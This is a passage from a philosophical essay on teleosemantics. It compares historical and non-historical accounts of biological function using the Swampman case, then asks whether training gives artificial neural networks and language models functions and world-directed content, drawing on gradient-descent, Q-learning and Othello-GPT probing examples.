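The argument from Swampman assumes that functions come from a history of selection. Several philosophers reject this assumption and define functions by how things are now, or by how they could easily be. If they are right, a theory could explain content in terms of functions and still allow that Swampman thinks.

Philosophers have reasons besides Swampman to look for such a definition. *Functions and mental representation* describes how genetic engineers could, given what is already known, produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the relevant sense. These people are harder to dismiss as imaginary than Swampman is. Teleosemanticists could say that these people's brains get functions from the engineers' purposes, but then their thoughts would have content only because of the engineers'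 thoughts. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object instead that on an etiological theory, saying that pumping is the function of someone's heart tells us about earlier hearts and nothing about how her body works now.

Any alternative to an etiological theory has to allow for malfunction to explain error. Suppose a baby, Rosa, is born with a heart that has only ever quivered, so a machine circulates her blood. On an etiological theory, her heart still has the function of pumping. We can test the alternatives by asking whether they also give her heart that function, whether they give functions to Swampman's organs, and what they imply about a computer that is playing chess while a fan cools its processor.

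### Contributions to a capacity

The most popular alternative is probably the systemic account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975. On this account, we choose a complex capacity of a system and work out how the activities of its parts produce that capacity. A part's function is what it contributes to the capacity. For example, if we want to explain how the body gets oxygen to its cells, the heart's function is to pump the blood that carries the oxygen.

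Swampman's heart makes this contribution from its first beat, so it has the same function as Davidson's. The fan also has a function, because it contributes to the computer's capacity to play long games without overheating. But Rosa's heart contributes nothing to her circulation, so it lacks the function of pumping and therefore is not malfunctioning. The account also seems to cover too much. Mossio and colleagues point out that small movements of air in a hurricane produce its large-scale pattern, but nobody thinks the parts of a hurricane have functions.

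Historical theorists accept that biologists analyse systems in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that the analysis does not by itself explain malfunction. Some systemic theorists reply that biology does not need a naturalistic notion of malfunction. Even if that is true, a theory of content still has to explain how states can be wrong. Carl Craver, who defends a systemic account, accepts that the choice of capacity depends on background assumptions from outside the theory. This may be harmless in physiology. But if what a state represents depended on which capacity an investigator chose to study, its content would depend on someone's interpretation and so would not be original.

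### Typical contributions to survival

Christopher Boorse, who imagined the accidental lions, counts only contributions to a system's goals as functions. The main goals of organisms are to survive and reproduce. He counts functioning as abnormal when it is statistically unusual. Most babies' hearts pump blood, so Rosa's is malfunctioning. Whether Swampman's heart has the function of pumping depends on whom we compare him with. It does if we compare him with people whose bodies are like his. But if we compare him only with members of his own species, and species depend on descent, there is nobody to compare him with.

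The historical theorist can object that disease could make malfunction statistically normal. Suppose an infection leaves 900 of every 1,000 babies with hearts that, like Rosa's, don't pump. The 100 hearts that pump are now unusual, but it would be absurd to say that the other 900 are working normally. Boorse could include earlier generations in the comparison, but then functions would depend on the past after all. Statistical norms suit content even less well, since most of a beaver's tail slaps could be false alarms.

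This approach also needs an account of goals. Its defenders usually say that a system has a goal if it compensates for disturbances, as our computer does when it speeds up its fan. By this standard, the computer has the goal of staying cool, so the fan has a function. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it up the side. Mark Bedau argues that such definitions cannot distinguish systems with goals from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium.

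Gualtiero Piccinini avoids this problem by counting only the goals of organisms. On his account, a function is a stable contribution to such a goal, whether a biological one like survival or one that people set for themselves. Requiring stability excludes lucky accidents, such as a belt buckle stopping a bullet. Rosa's heart is malfunctioning because human hearts regularly help people survive and hers does not. Swampman's heart presumably has a function, since it steadily keeps him alive. The fan has one too, but only because it serves the goals of the people who use the computer.

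The account has more trouble with an accidental copy of Rosa. The copy's heart has never contributed to anything, so it can malfunction only if we count it as the same type of thing as human hearts. A historical theorist can say that Rosa's own heart is of that type because it descends from earlier human hearts. Piccinini would need some other reason to say the same of the copy's heart.

### What would help

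Bence Nanay tries to do without such comparisons. He thinks that theories which appeal to other things of the same type are circular, the objection that Neander and Rosenberg tried to answer by tracing lineages. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, defines a trait's function by what would happen if that very trait did certain things. He uses the idea of possible worlds, which are ways that things could have been. Doing F is a function of a trait if and only if:

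1. There are relatively close possible worlds in which the trait does F and this contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness.
2. Some of these worlds are closer to the actual world than any in which the trait does F without contributing to the organism's fitness.

The second condition prevents traits from having endless functions. For example, paddling is not a function of Nanay's left foot. He could use the foot as a paddle, and swimming fast might increase his fitness by making him famous and attractive. But in the closest possible worlds where he paddles with it, he isn't an Olympic swimmer, and paddling doesn't increase his fitness. He allows that paddling may be a function of Michael Phelps's feet.

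Nanay says that Swampman's heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help Swampman survive. For the same reason, Rosa's heart and her accidental copy's heart seem to have this function. However, the closest world in which Rosa's heart pumps may be one where the machine is still circulating her blood. Her heart would then make no difference to her survival, so pumping would not be its function, just as paddling is not a function of Nanay's foot. Nanay could reply that which worlds count depends on what we are trying to explain, so a doctor can ignore worlds with the machine. But then whether Rosa's heart is malfunctioning also depends on what we are trying to explain.

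Neander and Rosenberg think Nanay's theory implies malfunctions where there are none. Many adults cannot digest lactose, and for people of some ancestries this is normal. Since digesting it might make them better nourished, the theory seems to imply that their digestive systems have this function and are failing to perform it. Nanay accepts that having a function is close to being useful, though he distinguishes being useful from actually being used. *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions* (2014) concludes that the property he describes is not what scientists normally mean when they attribute functions.

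Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, uses the theory to explain only the content of what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that guide bodily actions. To pick up a cup, for example, you need to represent its position, size and weight, though you usually do so unconsciously. Roughly, a state represents these properties if carrying information about them would contribute to your fitness. In his first minute, Swampman could therefore represent the position of a cup. The theory leaves open whether he could also believe that there is coffee in it.

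Accurate information can lead to disaster. Nanay imagines catching a hand grenade that someone throws him, and dying because he correctly represented its position and size. His reply to this case is that in some nearby worlds the same kind of information helps him duck. In the actual world, he says, his representation malfunctions because it is connected to the wrong beliefs and desires. This is an odd description of an accurate state that guided his hand to the right place. A historical theorist can say that the state did what such states were selected to do, and that the fault lay in his desire to catch the grenade.

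A computer has no inclusive fitness, so Nanay defines the functions of artefacts separately, in terms of their users' goals. Engineers designed the slinky as a tension spring for naval equipment, but its function now is to "walk" downstairs, because doing so would satisfy its users. The fan has a function in this sense. But a computer state that got its content from such a function would have only borrowed content.

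### Past fitness without selection

Marshall Abrams also defends teleosemantics without natural selection, but his version still depends on history. *Probabilistic Foundations of Teleology and Content* defines functions by comparing certain past probabilities and the fitnesses of certain ancestors, without mentioning selection. For example, pumping might be the function of Rosa's heart because ancestors whose hearts pumped were fitter than those whose hearts did not, even if it was a matter of luck which of them left descendants. Her heart could then malfunction. Swampman's heart has no function because he has no ancestors, and the computer's fan has no function either.

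Someone who thinks that functions require selection could object that a difference in fitness that never affected which traits survived does not explain why a trait is there. Abrams's approach also can't support the view that Swampman has thoughts, because it replaces selection with another fact about the past.

### Parts that keep the whole going

The organisational account begins with systems that help to maintain themselves. A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, which sustains the combustion that produces the flame. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of loop organisational closure. They argue that it explains a process's existence by its effects, as Wright wanted, without appealing to selection. It also sets a standard, since the process has to continue in a certain way or the system will cease to exist.

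They do not think that the parts of a flame have functions, because they all contribute to a single pattern. In a living cell, by contrast, the membrane keeps chemicals at suitable concentrations while DNA acts as a template for making proteins. On their account, a trait T of a system S has a function if and only if:

1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S.
2. The organisation of S helps produce and maintain T.
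3. S produces different structures that help maintain it in different ways.

A working heart meets all these conditions. Oxygen meets the first but not the second, because the body does not produce it. So although oxygen is useful to the body, it has no function.

Rosa's heart meets the second and third conditions but not the first. Mossio and colleagues call such a trait dysfunctional, because they define functions for types of trait, relative to the ways a class of systems can maintain itself. They therefore need a reason to put Rosa in the same class as people with working hearts. If the reason is that she descends from them, the account relies on history. If it is the way her body is now organised, the machine has to be taken into account. Mossio and colleagues say that a person who loses her sight has to shift to a different way of maintaining herself. By the same reasoning, perhaps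 Rosa has her own way of maintaining herself, in which her heart has no function.

Swampman is easier for this account. The lightning produced his heart, so at first he doesn't quite meet the second condition. But his body immediately starts maintaining the heart and soon replaces many of its proteins, so his organs would have functions almost from the start.

The computer fails the second condition because it does not make or repair its own parts. The fan cools the processor and the processor controls the fan, which looks like a similar loop, but a factory made them both, and a technician has to replace the fan when it breaks. Needing electricity from outside does not disqualify the computer, since organisms need food. Mossio and colleagues leave open whether a non-living system could have functions, and suggest that a network of chemicals might if it began producing its own membrane. They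 add that all known systems of the right kind are alive. Garson disagrees, and argues that many simple things that don't seem to be alive would meet the requirement.

Historical theorists can also object that the account gets some functions wrong. Doctors use the sound of the heart to diagnose disease, which helps keep patients and their hearts going. Mossio and colleagues therefore allow that making this sound may be a secondary function of the heart, though on an etiological theory it is a mere side effect. The account also seems to deny functions to reproductive organs, because they do not keep the individual alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, respond by extending the account to organisation that spans generations, which brings back something like a history, though not a history of selection.

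### Fit between map and territory

The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, which is separate from the talk with almost the same name, proposes that the meaning of a thing is what it has been optimised to reflect. It distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a process such as natural selection or training shaped it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves a purpose, however it came about. For instance, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by supposing that she wants to win.

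Similarly, we can predict a lot about Swampman's thoughts by supposing that they are optimised to fit the world, as a good map fits its territory. If structural optimisation is enough for meaning, his thoughts have meaning as soon as he appears, and the chess computer's states could have meaning too. On the same view of organs, Rosa's heart can malfunction as long as its chambers and valves are still recognisably suited to pumping. It is less clear what the view implies about a heart too deformed to show any sign of being suited to pumping.

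The author admits that if we adopt structural optimisation, we have to accept that a chance pattern in gas can mean something. Drifting particles have probably formed "1+1=2" for a moment somewhere in the universe, and the hypothesis that they form a true message predicts their arrangement very well. Historical optimisation avoids this result, and the author treats the decision between the two as a matter of choice. James Diacoumis suggests in a comment that the gas means nothing because no mechanism produces or uses the pattern as a representation, whereas Swampman has mechanisms of both kinds. But he accepts that without a history of selection, it may be unclear which mechanism counts as the consumer of the representation.

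A historical theorist could also argue that whether a thought fits the world depends on the rule for interpreting it, just as a map can be accurate under one rule for reading it and wrong under another. Millikan uses past successes to find the right rule. Without a history, we might choose the rule that makes most of Swampman's thoughts true. But many rules could do this, and if we prefer the one we find natural, the content of his thoughts seems to depend on us.

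### Does dropping history loosen the tie to life?

A theory that doesn't require a history of selection does not seem to make it easier for machines to have content, judging by the verdicts on the test cases.

| Account | Is Rosa's heart malfunctioning? | Does Swampman's heart have a function? | Does the computer's fan have a function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Statistical | Yes, while most hearts pump | Depends on the comparison | Yes, if the computer has goals |
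| Contribution to organisms' goals | Yes | Probably | Yes, through people's goals |
| Modal | Yes, if we ignore the machine | Yes | Yes, through users' goals |
| Past fitness | Yes | No | No |
| Organisational | Yes, if she is in the right class | Almost from the start | No |
| Structural optimisation | Yes, if its structure still suits pumping | Yes | Yes |

The systemic account and structural optimisation most readily allow machines to have functions or content, but neither easily yields a standard of error that is independent of an investigator or interpreter. Most of the other accounts base their standard on survival, fitness or the goals of living things. On these accounts, a computer usually has functions only because of the people who use it.

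On the organisational account, a system's parts can have functions only if the system keeps itself in existence. Millikan's theory does not require this. Suppose that a chess program improves because a computer repeatedly copies whichever versions win. The program's parts do nothing to keep the program or the computer in existence, so they would have no functions on the organisational account, but they might have functions on Millikan's theory because of this history. If a living cell came together by chance, its parts would have functions on the organisational account but not on Millikan's theory.

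## Does training give an artificial network functions of its own?

A chess program that improves because a computer keeps copying the versions that win has a history much like that of a species. But developers usually train an artificial network by adjusting a single network a little at a time, so it is less obvious that anything like selection has taken place.

### How training works

An artificial neural network is a large formula that turns some numbers into others. For example, it might turn the brightness of each point in a photograph into a probability that the photograph shows a cat. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights. A common way to train a network is to repeat three steps:

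1. The network produces an output for some example.
2. Another formula, called the loss, measures how far this output is from the target.
3. An algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the loss.

The simplest network has one weight, w, and turns an input x into the output wx. Suppose w = 0.2, x = 1 and the target is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size, which controls how far the weight moves, is 0.5.

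- The output is 0.2, so the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.
- The gradient is −0.8 × 1 = −0.8. It is negative, so increasing w would reduce the loss.
- The new weight is 0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.6.
- The output is now 0.6, so the error has fallen to 0.4 and the loss to 0.08.

Another step would raise the weight to 0.8 and halve the error again. As the error approaches zero, the weight almost stops changing.

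This procedure is called gradient descent, and it works the same way for networks with billions of weights. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, discusses AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, which means that its training examples came with the correct labels.

Language models start with pre-training, in which the targets come from the text itself. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text is "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training raises the probability the model assigns to "way".

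Most developers then train the model further on preferences or rewards. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a common method in which people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. The language model then produces new responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that highly rated ones become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of correct answers. A reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

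### Is this a kind of selection?

When the weight changed from 0.2 to 0.6, no variants competed and nothing reproduced. The new value had not yet done anything useful either. The algorithm raised the weight because the error at 0.2 indicated that a higher value would do better. This is a problem for etiological theories, which base functions on what earlier things actually did.

But training takes many steps. Once the weight is very close to 1, it stays there because its outputs are nearly right. If they had been wrong, training would have changed it. So we can explain why a trained network has the weight it has by pointing to what very similar weights did earlier in training. This is at least the kind of explanation that etiological theorists look for.

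An evolutionary search is closer to natural selection. Suppose a computer makes three networks with weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Their errors are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the computer deletes the first two and copies the third with small random changes. If the copies have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the last will have the smallest error, and the computer will copy it next. Here the variants compete and reproduce, and each must produce an output before the computer copies or deletes it.

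Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between. Suppose a network gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 70% of the time, and only A earns a reward. When the network gives A, the algorithm makes A more likely. The network then gives A more often because A was rewarded before, much as an animal pulls a lever more often because doing so produced food. The algorithm may still use a gradient to calculate the weight changes.

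| Method | Why the network changes | Do alternatives compete? | Does anything reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on examples with known answers | The algorithm calculates which change would reduce the error | No | No |
| Evolutionary search | Copies of the best networks replace the others | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Outputs that earned rewards become more likely | Yes, since making one more likely makes others less so | Only if repeating an output counts as copying it |

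### What the historical theories imply

Neander's definition of function applies only to organisms, so a network trained in any of these ways has no functions in her sense. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually allow functions to come from natural selection "or by some other similar process". This leaves open how similar the process has to be.

On Garson's account, a trait can get a function by outlasting others in the same population. Gradient descent doesn't obviously involve this, because it changes the values of the weights without removing any of them. The same difficulty arose for the rat's synapses. But developers sometimes delete the connections that contribute least, and they often train several networks and keep the best. So whether a network has functions on Garson's account could depend on details of its development that make no difference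 to how it works now.

Accounts that allow functions to come from learning, such as Shea's, apply more easily to artificial networks. But Shea allows only particular processes to give rise to functions, and justifies his choice by the way they help organisms achieve things robustly. He needs this restriction because something can persist because of an effect that is not its function. Butlin recalls Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, even though poisoning people is not the leak's function.

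Butlin argues that machine learning, like natural selection, can confer functions. Natural selection makes traits more or less common depending on how they affect reproduction, and training similarly preserves or changes combinations of weights depending on how they affect feedback. Both can build up complex adaptations gradually. Butlin accepts that the analogy is imperfect, but adds that learning always has a function because it is a product of either evolution or design.

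If training gives a network functions, we can also use its training to distinguish those functions from side effects. When the weight w rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the output for an input of 2 rises from 0.4 to 1.2. If training never included that input, this change is a side effect, like the thumping of a heart. A trained network can also malfunction. If a damaged disk later changes the weight from 1 to 0, the network will give the wrong output for an input of 1, and we can say it is failing to do what training shaped it to do.

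Different stages of training can confer different functions. As *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* points out, pre-training stabilises a disposition to continue texts in statistically likely ways. It does nothing to discourage the most likely continuation when that continuation is false, but training on preferences can, if the people comparing the responses notice the error.

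### Is training close enough to natural selection?

Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection. On their account, weights that reduce prediction errors are more likely to survive, just as traits that increase fitness are, and the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss. They concede that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. But they don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics, because in both cases optimisation creates a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

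Random mutation does not seem essential to function. If mutations were more often helpful than harmful, a trait that spread because it was helpful would still have a function. The more serious difference between natural selection and gradient descent is that selection can favour a mutation only after it has been useful, while gradient descent can produce an improved weight that has never been used. This difference matters less over long training runs, in which each small change builds on weights that have already been tested.

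The appeal to optimisation is weaker. Mathematicians often compare gradient descent to a marble rolling downhill, and a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl has no function of being there. A defender could reply that a weight changes because of what it does, while the marble only responds to the slope beneath it. The weight affects the output, and the comparison of the output with the target then affects the weight. This is a good reply, but it relies on feedback and not on optimisation as such. So the best case for functions in networks is that they learn, and training's resemblance to evolution is less important.

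### Functions without goals

Even if training gives a network functions, it may not give the network goals. Hearts have functions but do not pursue anything. Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet, and uses this example to criticise Dretske's theory of agency. On that theory, roughly, a system acts if it has learned to respond to some internal state in a certain way, partly because that state correlates with something in the environment. AlexNet seems to meet this condition, although it is strange to call it an agent. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training makes this pattern cause the answer "panda" because of the correlation.

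In 1993, Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks goals because its training never takes into account what its answers lead to. Reinforcement learning often does. Imagine a game in which a player must pick up a key, which scores nothing, before opening a door, which scores 10 points. A method called Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). After each action, it uses the following quantity to correct its estimate:

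R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, opening the door ends the game, and the algorithm makes each correction in full.

- The first time the program opens the door, the correction is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The estimate for opening the door therefore becomes 10.
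- The next time it picks up the key, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for picking up the key becomes 9, although this action never scores a point.

The program then picks up the key because this leads to points later. On Butlin's view, this sensitivity to the outcomes of actions gives a system goals. The system still has these goals if engineers stop its training and fix its weights, because its behaviour still results from the same learning process.

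Butlin denies that pre-training gives a language model goals, because the model's predictions do not affect which texts it receives next. Later training is harder to classify. If we count a whole response as one output and the reward follows immediately, the model is like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve this kind of problem as agents, because their choices do not change the situation they face. But if we count each word as an output, the early words do affect what comes next, and training can reinforce them because of what they lead to. The case for goals is clearer when training consists of long tasks, such as repairing a program over many attempts, in which each action changes the situation the model faces next.

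Many teleosemantic theories require only functions for content. A theory like Papineau's earlier one, which explains the content of beliefs in terms of desires, might also require something like goals.

### Copies

A company can run the same trained weights on thousands of computers at once, and most of these copies will never have been trained themselves. Etiological theories can still give them functions, because a copied network can inherit functions from the original, just as a newborn's heart has a function because of what earlier hearts did. On Millikan's theory, a copy has a function if the earlier network did something useful because of the weights that were later copied, and the copy exists because of that success. Copying also provides the reproduction that gradient descent lacks. If developers make more copies of the networks that work well and delete the rest, the process resembles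 natural selection much more closely than gradient descent does.

Distillation is a less exact kind of copying. Developers train a new network, the student, to give the same outputs as an existing one, the teacher. The student may be smaller and have quite different weights. Butlin considers a case of this kind, in which supervised learning produces a system that behaves exactly like one trained by reinforcement learning. In the game, the student would also pick up the key before going to the door. But on Butlin's view it would not be an agent, because it learned to pick up the key from the teacher's example, and nothing in its own training depended on whether keys lead to points.

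The student can still have functions from its own training, such as producing the answers that the teacher would give. Millikan's theory may allow it further functions. On this theory, customs have functions even though people copy each other's behaviour and not each other's brains. If the student copies the behaviour of picking up the key, and that behaviour persisted because it led to points, then the student's behaviour may also have the function of leading to points. Even so, each weight inside the student would not necessarily have the same function as some weight inside the teacher.

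### Networks made by chance

Suppose that a faulty computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a trained language model exactly. A network with these weights would produce the same answers as the trained model. According to etiological theories, the weights have no functions at first, because nothing they or earlier weights did explains why they are there. Butlin likewise accepts that Swampman lacks agency at first, which implies that a network like this would too.

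Landau and Keren (2026) suggest in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a language model's lack of an evolutionary past need not matter, since on Shea's view even Swampman could acquire content by learning. The accidental network could likewise acquire content if somebody trained it further. But many models run with fixed weights, so the network, unlike Swampman, might never learn anything. It could then answer questions for years without any of its states acquiring content through learning. If people found the file useful and copied it for that reason, however, the copies might have functions on Millikan's theory.

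A smaller version of this coincidence is quite possible. Developers usually start training from random weights, and the network with one weight could happen to start at exactly 1. Its error would be 0, so training would never change it. But training would have changed the weight if its outputs had been wrong, so the weight is still there partly because they were right. On an account that allows functions to come from retention, the weight could acquire a function without changing, even though training did not produce it. The important difference between weights would then be whether they had been tested.

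### Whose function is it?

People choose the loss, the examples and the rewards, but this does not show that a network's functions belong to its makers. A sheepdog's tendency to herd spreads because of what earlier dogs did, even though a breeder decides which dogs have puppies. Training can also have results that nobody wanted. Suppose engineers want a network to recognise cats, but every picture of a dog is mislabelled "cat". Training will then shape the network to respond to dogs. If functions come from training, responding to dogs is one of the network's functions, although its makers did not intend it.

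The alternative is to base a network's functions on what people use it for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system has the "deployment function" of doing whatever agents design, deploy or use it to do. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to this. For instance, a chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next token.

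Engineers usually do not know what the parts of a network do, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that these parts therefore can't get functions from anyone's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater partly because some of its minerals form tiny plates that stop it from cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so the paper concludes that forming the plates was a function of the minerals. By the same reasoning, the accidental network would have parts with functions as soon as people put it to use.

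This account suits researchers who study why networks fail at the tasks people give them. But if users started using the same chatbot to write fiction, the functions of its parts could change although nothing inside it had. Similarly, the vending machine becomes a detector of quarter-balboas when its owners ship it to Panama. So even if deployment functions are the most useful ones for engineers, the network does not have them independently of its users. Functions from training are better candidates for functions of the network's own, because they depend on what happened to the network and stay the same when people change their plans.

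Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that selection shaped for activities such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. On this view, when a language model is trained on preferences, its history of selection connects it to the world only indirectly, through the people who rate its responses.

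A trait can have a function even if it depends on others' preferences. Peahens' preferences helped shape the peacock's tail, for example, and attracting peahens is still one of the tail's functions. Similarly, a language model's own states could have the function of producing responses that people approve of. But the comparison doesn't show that these states have any function involving the facts the raters were judging. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also expresses doubt that current language models have the right history of selection to represent the world. It argues that after pre-training, their states represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, training can still give a network's states content, but there are limits to what that content can be about.

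## Are a language model's internal states about the world or about text?

Even if training gives a language model's internal states functions, and these functions are the model's own, we can still ask what the states have the function of tracking. When a model answers a question about where Paris is, some pattern of activity inside it makes "France" a likely next word. This pattern might represent that Paris is in France, or it might instead represent that "France" is the word that usually comes next, or that people would approve of the answer.

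Whether a model's internal state is about the world or about text depends partly on whether it has a world-involving function, meaning one whose success depends on how things are outside language and not only on which words follow which. A frog's prey detector clearly has such a function, since the frog gets food only if there is prey to catch. It is much less clear whether a state has one in a model that has only ever received text.

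### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up one string of characters and find other strings, but would never learn what any of them was about. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to rules, were in the same position. Language models process lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they face a similar difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem.

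Connecting words with pictures does not solve it. A model called CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions, so it connects its vectors for words with its vectors for images, but we would still have to explain what makes the image vectors about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a connection between a representation and the thing itself. Drawing on teleosemantics, they propose that an internal state has this connection if:

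1. The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Selection, which can include learning, has given the state the function of carrying this information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about enriched uranium because some of them have dealt with it, so a model trained on their texts has an indirect causal link to uranium. Most people's link is indirect too, and they can still think about uranium. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) makes a similar comparison. But *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that a historical chain from a word back through the training data to an object seems too thin an account of reference by itself. The same chain passes through writers, their beliefs and earlier texts, so the second condition has to explain why a state is about uranium rather than one of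 these.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which it achieves by predicting tokens. Describing the world accurately could be an ultimate function, just as an antelope's haemoglobin helps it reach better pasture by taking up oxygen. So an internal state could have a function that concerns the world as well as one that concerns words. They still need to show that training selected any states for describing the world.

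### Training for accuracy

Their main argument, in the 2025 revision of their paper, concerns the training that follows pre-training. They imagine that people compare pairs of responses and always prefer the more accurate one. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Training makes the preferred responses more likely.
2. It does this by favouring internal states that help the model produce them.
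3. A response is accurate only if it fits the facts.
4. So training favours these states because they carry information about the facts.
5. So the states have the function of carrying this information.

Suppose the model answers "Mali" when someone asks where Timbuktu is, and the rater prefers this to "Niger". Training then favours whatever state carried the information that Timbuktu is in Mali. If the model later says "Niger", the state has failed to perform its function. On this view, a model that is often wrong can still represent the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats false answers as consistent with the opposite view, that language models do not represent the world at all. False answers don't help decide between these views, because anything that can represent the world can also misrepresent it.

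The argument covers only subjects on which raters cared about accuracy, and raters may never have compared two answers about Paris. But training might have favoured a general mechanism for recalling where cities are. A state produced by this mechanism could then have a derived function, as the chameleon's new pattern does.

Grindrod objects that it would be odd for a fairly minor procedure to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since models owe their impressive abilities to pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, and that many simple animals have states with content. The reply is good, but their view has a consequence that some will find just as odd. Suppose a model that was only pre-trained ends up, by an extraordinary coincidence, with the same weights as one that was also trained on raters' preferences.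 The two models would respond identically to every prompt, but any states that got their content from the raters' preferences in the second model would lack that content in the first.

### Can prediction alone reach the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training could also select states for tracking the world. People can describe a single fact in many ways, so it is usually more efficient to store the fact than the descriptions. Suppose the training texts give the locations of 100 cities, each in the same 50 wordings. A model could memorise all 5,000 sentences, or it could store 100 locations and 50 wordings, which is only 150 items. This efficiency matters because pre-training minimises the error in predicting the next token, which Delétang and colleagues showed is mathematically equivalent to finding the most compact encoding of the text.

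However, the most compact encoding of a text preserves its mistakes. If the texts consistently put 3 of the 100 cities in the wrong country, a model that stored the true locations would predict those sentences badly, and training would push it towards the false ones. So the efficient model stores the locations given in the texts. When those locations are correct, it is because the writers knew where the cities were.

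Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. In one such task, researchers gave models the names of some colours with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of a new colour. Some evidence suggests that a model carries out a kind of optimisation while it processes such examples. If so, states that exist only while the model processes a prompt might have functions. But the examples are text, so we would again have to ask whether these states track colours or only the prompt's descriptions of them.

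### Othello-GPT

A clear example of an internal state that training for prediction favoured comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of games, and gave it no information about the board or the rules. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts list only where players put their discs, so predicting legal moves requires some way of keeping track of the colours.

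To find out whether the model did this, researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to read some fact from a network's activity. A *linear* probe just multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that Othello-GPT's activity encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and that a linear probe could read this encoding.

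Nanda and colleagues then changed the activity to see whether the model used this information. Suppose that Black opens on square d3. White can reply on e3, because this traps Black's disc on e4 between e3 and White's disc on e5. If the disc on e4 were White's, e3 would be illegal and c4 would become legal. When they made the activity encode one of the opponent's discs as the player's own, the model's predictions changed in this kind of way.

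*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the training games affected which squares the model relied on. A version trained on artificially generated games relied mainly on the squares that made a move legal, while one trained on championship games used much more of the board, as expert players do.

The experiments show that training on prediction can produce states that track something no transcript mentions, and that the model uses them. It is less clear that these states are about anything outside the text. The positions in an artificially generated game follow from the list of moves, even if nobody ever put a disc on a board, so we could also say that the states represent a complicated property of the list. The location of Paris does not follow from a text in this way. The transcripts also contain only legal moves, so a model that loses track of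 the board will predict badly, whereas a false belief that all writers share will never cause a bad prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, because their rules are fixed and their outcomes are definite. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* likewise cautions that a model that can track a board may not be able to track the wider world.

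### What probes and interventions can show

Gurnee and Tegmark found that the activity of Llama-2 models linearly encodes temporal structure and the spatial structure of real places, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* takes probe results as compelling evidence that language models' internal states carry information about the world. But carrying information isn't enough for meaningful content, since tree rings do that too. Like Shea, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* holds that a correspondence with the world grounds content only if it helps explain how the model succeeds at a task.

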